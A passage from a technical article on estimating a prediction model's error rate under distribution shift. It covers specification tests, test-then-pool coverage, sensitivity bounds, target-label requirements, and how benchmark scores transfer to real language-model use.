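Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence for the linking assumption. Suppose an investigator considers covariate shift and a bias of 5 points equally likely. A test that doesn't reject raises the probability of covariate shift from 50% to only 53%. If the alternative is a bias of 15 points, the probability rises to 82%, so the test can still rule out gross violations. Qiu and colleagues warn that their test may lack power and that a high p-value is not strong evidence for an assumption.

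An interval for the bias is more informative than the p-value. The covariate shift estimate is 5 points below the plain average, with a margin of error of about 11 points (1.96 × 0.054), so the 95% interval for its bias runs from 16 points too low to 6 points too high.

More target labels would help the test, but they would also reduce the need for source data. The test would need about 460 target labels to detect a bias of 5 points 80% of the time, if the source data still removed four-fifths of the variance. With 460 labels, the plain average of the target losses would already have an interval of plus or minus 4 points.

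### Data that satisfy each assumption

Qiu and colleagues also altered the HIV data to create four datasets, each built to satisfy one assumption. For the shared input distribution, they assigned people to the two populations at random and deleted the source outcomes. For the shared label distribution, they deleted the source inputs instead. For covariate shift, they used half of the data to estimate the probabilities of infection and of belonging to the target population given the inputs. They kept the inputs of the other half and drew new outcomes and populations independently from these probabilities. For label shift, they drew inputs and populations independently among people with the same outcome, and replaced 10% of the input values with random ones to avoid ties.

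Each dataset again had 50 target labels for estimation, and many more for checking the result. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Assumption built into the data | Held-back error rate | Target labels only | With source data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared input distribution | 0.10 | 0.06 (0.034) | 0.06 (0.033) | above 0.99 |
| Shared label distribution | 0.10 | 0.12 (0.046) | 0.14 (0.035) | 0.53 |
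| Covariate shift | 0.22 | 0.20 (0.057) | 0.23 (0.030) | 0.51 |
| Label shift | 0.27 | 0.20 (0.057) | 0.21 (0.056) | 0.07 |

Assuming covariate shift halved the interval's length, as it had with the real data, and this time the estimate was close to the held-back value. The test didn't reject any of the four true assumptions, although it came close to rejecting label shift, for which the two standard errors are almost equal and z is therefore unstable. One dataset per assumption is too few to estimate how often the intervals contain the risk or how often the test rejects a true assumption.

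In a final analysis, the investigators assumed covariate shift to compare the two HIV models that had agreed on all 50 labelled target people. The second model was a logistic regression trained on the same source data as the first. The estimated difference in error rates was −0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 0.3. In the held-back data, the difference was +0.2 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.6. Both intervals include zero, so they don't show which model is better, but they do show that the error rates are close. The specification test cannot check covariate shift here because SE₀ is zero, which makes SE₀² − SE² negative.

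### Testing the conditions directly

An investigator can compare the distributions that are equal under the assumption, instead of comparing two estimates of the risk. This is easiest when the assumption is that the two populations share an input distribution. The investigator trains a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, then repeats this many times with the population indicators shuffled. If the classifier does better with the real indicators than with almost all the shuffled ones, the investigator concludes that the distributions differ. This permutation test has the correct false-alarm rate for any distribution of inputs.

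Testing label shift with a few classes requires the same comparison within each class, for instance between sick people in the source and sick people in the target. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that when the conditioning variable is discrete, a test can have a guaranteed false-alarm rate and still detect any violation with enough data. However, if 10 of the 50 target patients are sick, the comparison among sick people has only 10 points from the target.

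Covariate shift is harder to test because it requires Y to have the same distribution in both populations for every value of x. An ordinary test comparing the pairs (X, Y) in the source with those in the target doesn't work. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out that such a test may reject only because the inputs differ, which covariate shift allows.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, describe two solutions. The first weights the source points by w(x), so that their input distribution matches the target's, and then uses an ordinary two-sample test to compare the source and target (X, Y) pairs. This works only if the estimated weights are accurate. The second tests whether Y is independent of the population indicator A given X. Standard tests of this kind assume that the number of points from each population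 is random, so the method draws these numbers at random and discards a few points.

Hu and Lei's earlier paper, *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020), introduced a test based on ranks. The test scores each point by how much more typical its label is of one population than of the other, given its input, then ranks the target scores among the weighted source scores. Under covariate shift the average rank is one half, and with a good score any violation changes it. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) develops this approach further.

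In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), Shah and Peters prove a theorem that limits all of these methods. If X is continuous and the investigator assumes nothing else about the distribution, a test whose false-alarm rate never exceeds 5% detects any given violation at most 5% of the time. Lee, Cha and Kim prove the same for two samples of fixed size.

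To see why, suppose that infection is more common in the target than in the source at every age in years. Imagine a world where the sixth decimal place of a person's age determines both where they live and their risk of infection. Covariate shift holds in that world, because exact age accounts for the whole difference. But no two people in a sample have exactly the same age, so the data look the same as in a world where covariate shift fails. A test that rarely rejects in the world where covariate shift holds must also rarely reject in the one where it fails.

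Most practical tests guarantee only that, for any given distribution, the false-alarm rate approaches 5% as the sample grows. Sutherland shows that even a test of this kind detects some violations hardly more than 5% of the time, however large the sample. Sutherland also constructs one that detects every violation more than 5% of the time and eventually detects all those above a chosen size.

The practical response is to assume that the distribution of Y changes smoothly with x, so that people with similar inputs are comparable. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) studies tests that sort people with similar inputs into bins and shuffle the population indicators only within each bin. *Kernel conditional tests from learning-theoretic bounds* (2025) derives guarantees for its tests from error bounds for regression methods. These tests can show for which inputs the two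 populations differ, which could tell a hospital which of its patients the source data represent badly. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) addresses the case of many inputs and labels with several components, which remains difficult.

The HIV inputs are all categories, so the theorem does not apply to them, but having only 50 target labels is still a severe limit. Even if each of the seven inputs had only two categories, there would be 128 kinds of people, more than twice the number of labelled target people. Pooling across groups helps if the populations differ in the same direction in every group. But even if the investigator knew the source's conditional loss exactly, the average deviation from it among the 50 people would have a standard error of about 5 points.

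A direct test may also reject because of a difference that does not affect the risk. An investigator who cares only about the risk can avoid most such rejections by testing the loss ℓ(X, Y) instead of Y.

### What choosing by test does to the interval

An analyst could test the assumption first, then report the narrow interval if the test doesn't reject it and the wide one if it does. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) notes that econometrics textbooks recommend this kind of procedure. In clinical trials that borrow patients from outside studies, it is called "test-then-pool".

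The problem is that the reported interval ignores the choice. In large samples, r̂ is independent of the gap that the test examines. Passing the test therefore does nothing to correct the interval around r̂ when there is a bias. With the standard errors from the HIV study, the interval that this procedure reports contains the risk this often:

| Bias of the covariate shift estimate | Target labels only | Interval chosen by the test |
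|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 92% |
| 3 points | 95% | 78% |
| 5 points | 95% | 56% |
| 10 points | 95% | 45% |
| 15 points | 95% | 77% |

The procedure's coverage is lowest at moderate biases, which are large enough to make the narrow interval often miss the true risk but too small for the test to detect reliably. Even without any bias, coverage falls short of 95%, because the test switches to the wide interval exactly when the target sample is unusual.

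*Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) describes the same weakness in studies that combine a small trial with observational data. The test rarely rejects, so investigators pool the observational data even when those data are biased. *Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022) calls test-then-pool a high-risk, high-reward strategy, because a test with low power also rarely discards good data. For panel data, *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data* (2014) warns that choosing a model by a preliminary test can affect confidence intervals in ways that range from benign to very harmful.

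Testing several assumptions also gives the investigator more freedom to choose a result. In the HIV study, the three assumptions that passed gave estimates from 0.19 to 0.26. Someone who wanted the model to look good could have reported 0.19 and cited the p-value of 0.41. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking the assumptions on subject-matter grounds and reporting all the estimates.

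Gao and Yang (2023), in *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples*, pool a small random survey with a large sample of unknown quality, such as a web panel, if a test finds them comparable. They then construct an interval that accounts for the choice of whether to pool. If the test statistic is very large, the samples are clearly not comparable, and an ordinary interval around the random survey's estimate is valid. Otherwise, they compute how the choice would affect the error under every possible size of bias and use the worst case. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time in large samples, but it is wider than one that ignores the choice. They also set the test's threshold to minimise the estimated mean squared error, instead of fixing it at the 5% level.

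Qiu and colleagues suggest splitting the data, choosing the assumption on one part and estimating the risk on the other. This prevents the same random errors from affecting both the choice and the estimate, but it does not remove a bias that the test missed. With 50 target labels, an even split would also leave only 25 for a test that is already weak with all of them. In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) recommend combining the two estimates instead of choosing between them, in a way that limits the error from a bias of unknown size.

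## When the linking assumption is false

An investigator may doubt all four linking assumptions. A specification test with 50 target labels will rarely resolve these doubts, and without any target labels the data cannot resolve them.

### Two error rates from the same data

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that knowing the source distribution and the distribution of the target inputs exactly is not enough to find an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target. An investigator also needs assumptions that leave only one possible distribution of Y given X in the target.

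The flag example from the section on label shift shows the problem. The model flags 80% of sick and 10% of healthy people in a source population that is half sick, and 24% of people in the target. With the flag as the only input, the two estimates of the error rate differ because label shift and covariate shift imply different things about the target:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
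| Flagged people who are sick | 67% | 89% |
| Unflagged people who are sick | 5% | 18% |
| Prevalence | 20% | 35% |
| Error rate of the model | 12% | 16.5% |

Both accounts fit the 24% flag rate exactly, so collecting more unlabelled inputs would not help. Without any assumption, every error rate from 0% to 100% fits too. Labels for about 30 flagged target patients would usually be enough to distinguish the two accounts, because the share of flagged patients who are sick is 67% in one and 89% in the other. If 78% of the labelled patients were sick, both accounts would probably be wrong.

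Every method for estimating accuracy without target labels therefore depends on some assumption about the shift, stated or not. Garg and colleagues also propose such a method. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source points below it equals the model's source error rate, then estimate the target error rate as the share of target points below the same threshold. On image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the only target data it uses is the model's confidence on the inputs, so in the example it would give the same estimate whichever column was true.

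### How often Y given X changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied models trained on US census and traffic data from one place or period and used in another. They split each drop in accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different distribution of Y given X. To do this, they compared the two populations on the kinds of input that occur in both. These are some of their results for a tree-based model:

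| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California, South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

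The researchers constructed the last shift by sampling the two age groups in different proportions. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of populations. In 87% of these pairs, a change in Y given X accounted for over half of the drop, so an estimate that assumed covariate shift would have missed most of it.

The 87% describes only pairs in which accuracy had fallen a lot, so it doesn't show how often Y given X changes in general. It also isn't evidence against label shift, which usually changes Y given X as well. Liu and colleagues expect the problem to be less severe for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

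Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause many of these changes. When they added a variable recording how well people speak English, the drop between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. An investigator who doubts covariate shift should therefore first ask which variable is missing from X. With labels from both populations, the investigator can also see where the difference lies. Liu and colleagues fitted a model of income in each place and found that the two models disagreed most on college-educated women in full-time work.

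Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, tested the covariate shift assumption on psychology experiments that many laboratories had repeated with the same protocol. The data covered 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For every pair of sites, they treated one as the source and the other as the target, and adjusted the source result for differences in characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then computed a 95% prediction interval for the target site's observed result.

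The intervals contained the target result less than 95% of the time, with or without the adjustment. Coverage was sometimes worse after adjusting because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjusting also did not reliably bring the source result closer to the target result. Jin and colleagues cite similar findings from welfare-to-work programmes, where differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

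This is troubling because the laboratories were trying to do the same thing, and two hospitals usually are not. On the other hand, these studies estimated treatment effects, and a few demographic variables are often poor predictors of how someone responds to a psychology experiment. A prediction model's inputs are usually more informative about its label.

### Faults in the data pipeline

The covariate shift assumption can also fail because of how the data are recorded, even when people haven't changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. Inactive users are more likely to cancel. If a software fault prevents the system from matching some users to their listening records, it records their activity as zero, although they are listening as much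 as before. Users with zero recorded activity are then less likely to cancel than they were in the source data.

The researchers simulated both kinds of change and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error of the estimate. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, while optimal transport matches each new record to a labelled one and assumes that only the way data are recorded has changed.

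| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the activity records were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true and was worse than no correction when it was false. When both changes occurred, neither method beat the source score. Leest and colleagues suggest using the pipeline's logs to identify which records it lost, reproducing that fault in the labelled source data, and correcting for the change in population separately. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

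### Estimating the hidden shift from the visible one

The psychology data violated covariate shift, but Jin and colleagues found that the hidden shift was smaller than the visible one for most pairs of sites, and that it tended to be larger where the visible shift was larger. They measured the visible shift as t, the root mean square of the differences between the two sites' means on each recorded characteristic, in standard deviations. They measured the hidden shift as the part of the target result that the adjustment left unexplained, divided by the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in the source.

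Applied to a model's risk, this suggests the interval

r̂ ± t · s,

where r̂ is the estimate under covariate shift and s is the standard deviation of ℓ(X, Y) − m(X) in the source. In the example with easy and hard cases, s is 0.27. If the characteristics of two hospitals' patients typically differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the interval extends 2.7 percentage points on either side of r̂.

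In the psychology data, intervals of this kind reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small chance events disturb the population, such as who happened to be on campus that week. In this model, these events affect recorded and unrecorded variables about equally, so the sample means of recorded characteristics indicate how large the effects were.

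The reasoning fails when somebody chose the populations for their recorded characteristics. In the example, hard cases make up 20% of the source and 70% of the target, a difference of 1.25 standard deviations, so the interval would be 19% plus or minus 34 points. In a third dataset, researchers had deliberately picked 13 diverse groups of participants, and the intervals were valid but much wider than necessary. Matching the populations is more dangerous. If a study recruits people so that age and gender match across sites, t is close to zero however large the hidden shift is, and the interval is far too narrow.

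### Bounds from a sensitivity parameter

An investigator can instead state how badly covariate shift might fail and compute the risks that remain possible. One way is to assume that, for every kind of input, the odds of an error in the target are at most Γ times higher or lower than in the source. Γ = 1 is covariate shift. For the easy and hard cases, which make up 30% and 70% of the target, the limits are:

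| Γ | Error rate on easy cases | Error rate on hard cases | Error rate in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 3.4% to 7.3% | 18% to 33% | 14% to 26% |
| 2 | 2.6% to 9.5% | 14% to 40% | 11% to 31% |
| 3 | 1.7% to 13.6% | 10% to 50% | 7.5% to 39% |

These ranges ignore sampling error, which widens them at both ends.

The most useful figure may be the value of Γ at which a decision changes. If the hospital accepts an error rate of up to 25%, the model passes as long as Γ is at most about 1.45. Doctors who know both hospitals can then discuss whether similar patients might differ by that much. Investigators cannot settle this from the data without target labels, but those with labels from several earlier hospitals can check how large the odds ratios between those hospitals were.

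Jin and colleagues compared their intervals with related bounds, which assume a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reweighted source and the target. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. If the model errs equally often on every kind of input, a limit of 0.01 allows a 19% error rate to range from 14% to 25%, about the same range as Γ = 1.5. The researchers set the limit from the differences they had observed between pairs of sites, which an investigator without target outcomes could not do. The bounds then had the intended coverage but were much wider than the intervals based on the visible shift. A worst-case bound allows for a shift that changes the outcomes in the most harmful way, and accidental differences between sites rarely do that.

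### Shifts in a few features

A weaker linking assumption can sometimes replace one that is too strong. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) discusses sparse joint shift, which allows the label and a few features to change together. The remaining features must have the same distribution in both populations, given the label and those few features. If no features may change with the label, this is ordinary label shift.

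Suppose that only the joint distribution of age and disease differs between the source and the target. Label shift then holds within each age group, and the investigator can solve the flag-rate equation separately for younger and older people. For example, suppose the model flags 80% of sick people at any age, but 10% of healthy younger people and 30% of healthy older people. In the target, half of the people are older, and the model flags 17% of the younger group and 45% of the older group.

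For younger people, the prevalence is (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70 = 10%, and the error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%. For older people, the prevalence is (0.45 − 0.30)/0.50 = 30%, and the error rate is 27%. The error rate in the whole target population is therefore 19%. If four-fifths of the source were younger and half of each age group in the source were sick, assuming ordinary label shift would give 15.5%.

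The investigator has to know which features belong in the group that may change. The more features the group includes, the fewer remain for estimating the class proportions, and if it includes all of them, the assumption rules nothing out. Amoukou and colleagues search for the group by reweighting the source with different sets of features, then pick the smallest set that reproduces the target inputs almost as well as the best set does. This works if only one such set exists. In the flag example, a change in prevalence and a change in the flag rate both reproduce the 24% exactly, so no search could distinguish them.

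Amoukou and colleagues estimate the risk with a simpler method. They divide each feature and the model's output into ten bins, then choose the source weights closest to uniform that give every bin its target share. They report errors 30% to 70% smaller than earlier methods' across several shifts. However, the weights depend only on the inputs, so the weighted data keep the source's distribution of Y given X. In the flag example, the method would therefore estimate 16.5%, which is wrong if label shift holds.

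Their theoretical guarantee requires that some single model perform well in both the weighted source and the target. They say that if no such model exists, no reweighting method can be expected to work.

### Mixing a biased and an unbiased estimate

If a few target labels are available, the investigator can average the two estimates instead of choosing one. Let the average of the target losses have a standard error of SE₀ = 0.06, and let an estimate based on source labels have a standard error of SE₁ = 0.02 and a bias of b = 0.05. If the estimates are independent, the source-based one should get the weight

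SE₀² / (SE₀² + SE₁² + b²) = 0.0036/0.0065 = 55%.

The mixture has a root-mean-square error of 0.040, compared with 0.060 for the target labels alone and 0.054 for the source-based estimate alone.

This calculation uses b, which the investigator doesn't know. The natural estimate of b is the difference between the two estimates, but its standard error, √(0.06² + 0.02²) = 0.063, is larger than the bias. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, point out that when the two estimates are independent, the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the risk, because the noise in the target labels affects the estimates of both.

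Suppose the source-based estimate is a made-up number. It contains no information about the risk, so we should not expect any way of combining it with the target data to reduce the error at every possible value of the true risk. A classic result in statistics rules out such an improvement for normally distributed data, where no estimator of a single mean has a smaller mean squared error than the sample average at every possible value of that mean.

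A mixture can still help when the bias is small and do little harm when it is large. Oberst and colleagues study a simple version that puts the observed difference between the estimates in place of b in the formula for the weight. The table gives its root-mean-square error in the example, assuming normally distributed estimates:

| Bias of the source-based estimate | Target labels only | Source-based estimate only | Best mixture if the bias were known | Mixture with the bias estimated |
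|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.102 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.151 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.301 | 0.059 | 0.063 |

Estimating the bias removes most of the gain from mixing when the source data are good, but the mixture is never much worse than the target labels alone. It does better than them when the bias is below about 0.09, a value Oberst and colleagues call the bias threshold. In their simulations, this estimator had a higher threshold than the other recent proposals in every setting. Some of the others did not return to the unbiased estimate even when the bias became very large. Oberst and colleagues advise against mixing if a large bias is likely from the start.

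These results are about the error of the estimate and don't provide a confidence interval. An interval is possible if the investigator can defend a limit B on the size of the bias, for example from a sensitivity analysis. A mixture that gives the source-based estimate a fixed weight w has a bias of at most wB, so the half-width

w · B + 1.96 · √((1 − w)² SE₀² + w² SE₁²)

guarantees at least 95% coverage for any bias up to B. With B = 0.05 and w = 0.75, the interval extends 7.9 points on either side, compared with 11.8 points for the target labels alone. A suitable weight shortens the interval whenever B is below those 11.8 points. If the bias exceeds B, the guarantee is lost.

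### How many target labels are enough

When no linking assumption or limit on the bias is credible, the investigator must collect target labels. The number needed depends on how detailed the answer has to be. For the overall error rate, the investigator can use the sample-size formula for an average, regardless of the number of classes. If the error rate is 24%, 70 labels give an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points.

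Estimating how a model performs on every class takes many more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that output a set of possible labels, which must contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, for each class separately. The model scores how badly each label fits the input, and the set includes the labels whose scores fall below the threshold for their class. The task is to find these thresholds for the target population.

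Han and colleagues first prove that, if the shift can take any form, source labels and unlimited unlabelled target inputs are not enough to guarantee valid sets that are no larger than necessary. Two target populations can have the same input distribution but need different thresholds, so a rule that is valid for both must produce unnecessarily large sets for one of them. Returning every label is always valid but uninformative.

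With K classes and an allowed error of ε in each threshold, the number of target labels must grow like

K · log K / ε².

Halving the allowed error takes four times as many labels, as it does when estimating an average. The factor K appears because each class has its own threshold, and the factor log K because all the thresholds must be right at the same time. Han and colleagues prove that their method needs no more than this order of labels when the scores are well behaved near the thresholds, and that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can do better in the worst case. A particular deployment may need fewer labels, and under pure label shift the source thresholds remain valid without any target labels.

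The same growth appears if an investigator wants the model's error rate within each class. Suppose each rate is about 24% and all the intervals, at plus or minus 10 points, must hold together with 95% confidence:

| Classes | Labels per class | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 144 | 1,440 |
| 100 | 221 | 22,100 |

These totals hold only if the investigator can choose how many examples of each class to label. Usually nobody knows the class of a target example before labelling it, so finding enough examples of a rare class takes more labels. With ten classes, the method of Han and colleagues needs at least 57 labels from a class before it can set any useful threshold at 90% coverage and 95% confidence. If the class makes up 2% of the target population, the investigator would need to label about 2,850 randomly chosen examples to find 57 of that class.

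## Language models: from benchmark prompts to real use

Developers usually test a language model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with gradable answers. Users later send other prompts, and grading the answers to those takes human time. Estimating how well the model will work for these users is the same problem as estimating how well a medical model will work at a new hospital.

Here X is the prompt and Y is the grade that a human or another trusted grader gives the model's answer. Benchmark prompts are the source (A = 1) and users' prompts are the target (A = 0). With a loss of 1 for a rejected answer and 0 for an accepted one, r is the share of users' prompts for which the grader would reject the model's answer. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so m(x) is the chance that the grader rejects its answer to x.

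Real prompts can differ considerably from benchmark prompts. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company whose staff send its language models about 100,000 queries a month, mostly built from a small set of templates. Text classification and information extraction make up about 63% of the traffic. In the company's test set, the number of prompts from each template is proportional to the square root of the template's traffic. A template with 10,000 queries gets ten times as many test prompts as one with 100, although staff use it a hundred times as often. An estimate of the risk in production must therefore weight each test prompt in proportion to the square root of its template's traffic.

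### When the same prompt gets different grades

Under covariate shift, a given prompt has the same distribution of grades whether it comes from a benchmark or a user, but hard questions may be more common among user prompts. This assumption fails if something outside the prompt changes the answer or the grade.

A model's benchmark scores can also depend on the product around it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical benchmark prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat websites and the API, the interface that programmers use. Scores were 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites on average. Importance weighting would correct none of this gap, because the prompts were the same and every weight would equal 1.

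The gap also changed some rankings. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5 points through the API but scored slightly lower on the website. Chat products add hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, to what the user types. Adding publicly circulating copies of these system prompts to the API prompts barely changed the average gap, from 6.5 to 6.4 points for the five systems with such copies. Providers don't disclose which version of a model answers on the website, so part of the gap may come from differences between model versions.

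Wang and colleagues switched off tools such as web search where they could. In ordinary use these tools are often on, and a model with web search can answer a question about this morning's news that it would get wrong without it.

Performance also depends on conversation history. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that, across six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when simulated users revealed what they wanted over several messages than when they gave complete instructions at once. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to misunderstandings between user and model rather than a lack of ability. The grade for a response to a message such as "make it shorter" depends on the earlier messages as well. An investigator can include those messages in X, but a benchmark of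 single prompts then has no overlap with long conversations.

Benchmark graders and users may also apply different standards. An arithmetic benchmark may accept any answer that ends in the right number, while a user who wanted an explanation would reject some of those answers. If users reject an additional 5% of all answers to every kind of prompt, the benchmark score is 5 points too optimistic even when it is perfectly weighted to match the prompts in real use. Having the same people grade random samples of the benchmark answers and the answers from real use would reveal the difference.

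### Shifts in real users' prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how prompts vary between months, groups of users and places. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024, in which people received free access in return for sharing their data. They kept the first prompt and response of 479,000 English conversations, identified users by IP address, and grouped them by when they first appeared and how often they wrote.

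They then trained three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) further on 27 sets of these conversations, which gave 81 models. They ran 192 comparisons, each between a model trained on prompts from the test setting, such as California, and one trained on prompts from another setting, such as Tokyo. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The table shows the results for the model trained on prompts from the other setting. Similarity is the MAUVE score, which was 0.96 for random samples of all the prompts.

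| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's average "loss" of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. If two equally good models tied as often as those in the first row, each would win about 41% of the time, so training on older prompts did little harm. This may be because much of the training data in those comparisons came from the same months.

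The results for user groups are harder to interpret. Prompts from different groups resembled each other slightly more than prompts from different months did, yet the loss rate was twice as high. Repetition may be part of the reason. Frequent users often sent variations on one template, so a model trained on a group's prompts may have seen near-copies of the test prompts, even though the researchers removed exact overlaps.

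No human graded these answers. The models learned from answers by OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o may favour answers in a similar style. LENS also never compares grades for the same prompt in two populations, so it doesn't test covariate shift. It does show that the distribution of X varies a lot among real users, so an unweighted benchmark score may describe few of them.

### Weights on text

Few prompts occur twice word for word, so if x is the exact text, almost every x belongs to only one population and there is almost no overlap. Investigators therefore replace the text with a numerical representation h(X). This is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) uses such a representation to compare language models from human preferences, and uses importance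 weights to extend the comparison to another population of prompts.

A weight based on h(X) corrects only the differences that h captures. Suppose the easy and hard cases from earlier sections are prompts, and h captures their topic but not their difficulty. If each topic is equally common in both populations, all the weights equal 1, and the estimated error rate is the benchmark's 9% instead of the true 19%. A more detailed representation could capture difficulty, but it would also make the populations easier to tell apart and the weights more extreme.

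In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested such weights on two collections of programming problems. They computed an embedding of each problem, estimated the density of the embeddings in each collection, and used the ratio of the two densities to predict scores on one collection from scores on the other. For four CodeLlama models, the predictions were off by 1.1 points on average on a 100-point scale. When they estimated the densities with a Gaussian mixture instead, the error was about 30 points.

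The 1.1 points are less impressive than they look because the two collections were probably about equally hard for these models, which left little shift to correct. Some simpler methods had errors of the same size but opposite sign when predicting in the two directions, as they would if they just returned the source average, and those errors averaged 1.7 points.

### How much the omitted information can matter

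*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) bounds the error from information that h(X) leaves out. This information may be in the text, such as the logic of a question, or outside it, such as who wrote the question.

Let w and m be the weight and the conditional loss given all the relevant information, and let w_h and m_h be the versions that depend only on h(X). As before, the bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the two errors, here w − w_h and m − m_h. Its size is at most

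c · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν,

where

- σ is the standard deviation of the loss around m_h in the source
- ν is the square root of the average of w_h² in the source
- C_Y² is the share of the variance σ² that the omitted information explains
- C_D² is the proportion by which the omitted information would raise the average squared weight
- c is the correlation, ignoring its sign, between w − w_h and m − m_h.

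The investigator can estimate σ and ν but must assume values for c, C_Y and C_D. In the example, where h contains no information about difficulty, σ is 0.286 and ν is 1. Difficulty explains 8% of the variance of the loss, so C_Y is 0.28, and it raises the average squared weight from 1 to 2.56, so C_D is 1.25. With c = 1, the product of all five is 0.10, which equals the difference between 9% and 19%. Omitting a variable that explains only 8% of the variance can therefore cause an estimate to miss about half of the errors.

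One way to choose plausible values is to remove a known feature from h and measure how much the weights and predicted losses change. In their main evaluation, Lin and colleagues instead chose the values by working backwards from known answers. The source was MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and the target was MATH-Perturb, which alters those problems either superficially or in ways that require a different solution. They estimated GPT-4.1's performance on the altered problems using representations ranging from word counts to GPT-4.1's own.

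The doubly robust estimates were too optimistic for both kinds of alteration, and more so when the solution changed. Most representations made the original and altered problems look almost alike, so the weights had little effect. The difference was largest in GPT-4.1's own representation. The model had probably also seen the MATH problems in training but not the altered ones. If so, its grades on the source problems partly reflect memory, which weights based on h cannot correct.

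As the assumed strength of the omitted information increased, the worst-case estimate eventually matched the true performance. This match doesn't test the bound, because any estimate that grows steadily more pessimistic must match the true performance at some point. Testing the bound would require fixing the three values before looking at the target grades.

In the other experiments, Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models on Amazon reviews with simulated labels, sentences rated for emotion, and hate speech on Reddit and Gab. Training against a moderately pessimistic bound gave better performance in the target population than the doubly robust method, but too much pessimism made performance worse. None of these experiments used prompts to a chatbot.

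### Cheap signals and deployment weights

Human grades are scarce, but another language model can judge every answer. If people also grade a random sample of answers to users' prompts, prediction-powered inference can combine their grades with the model's judgments. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose LACE, a method that includes an estimator for the case where people have graded only benchmark answers.

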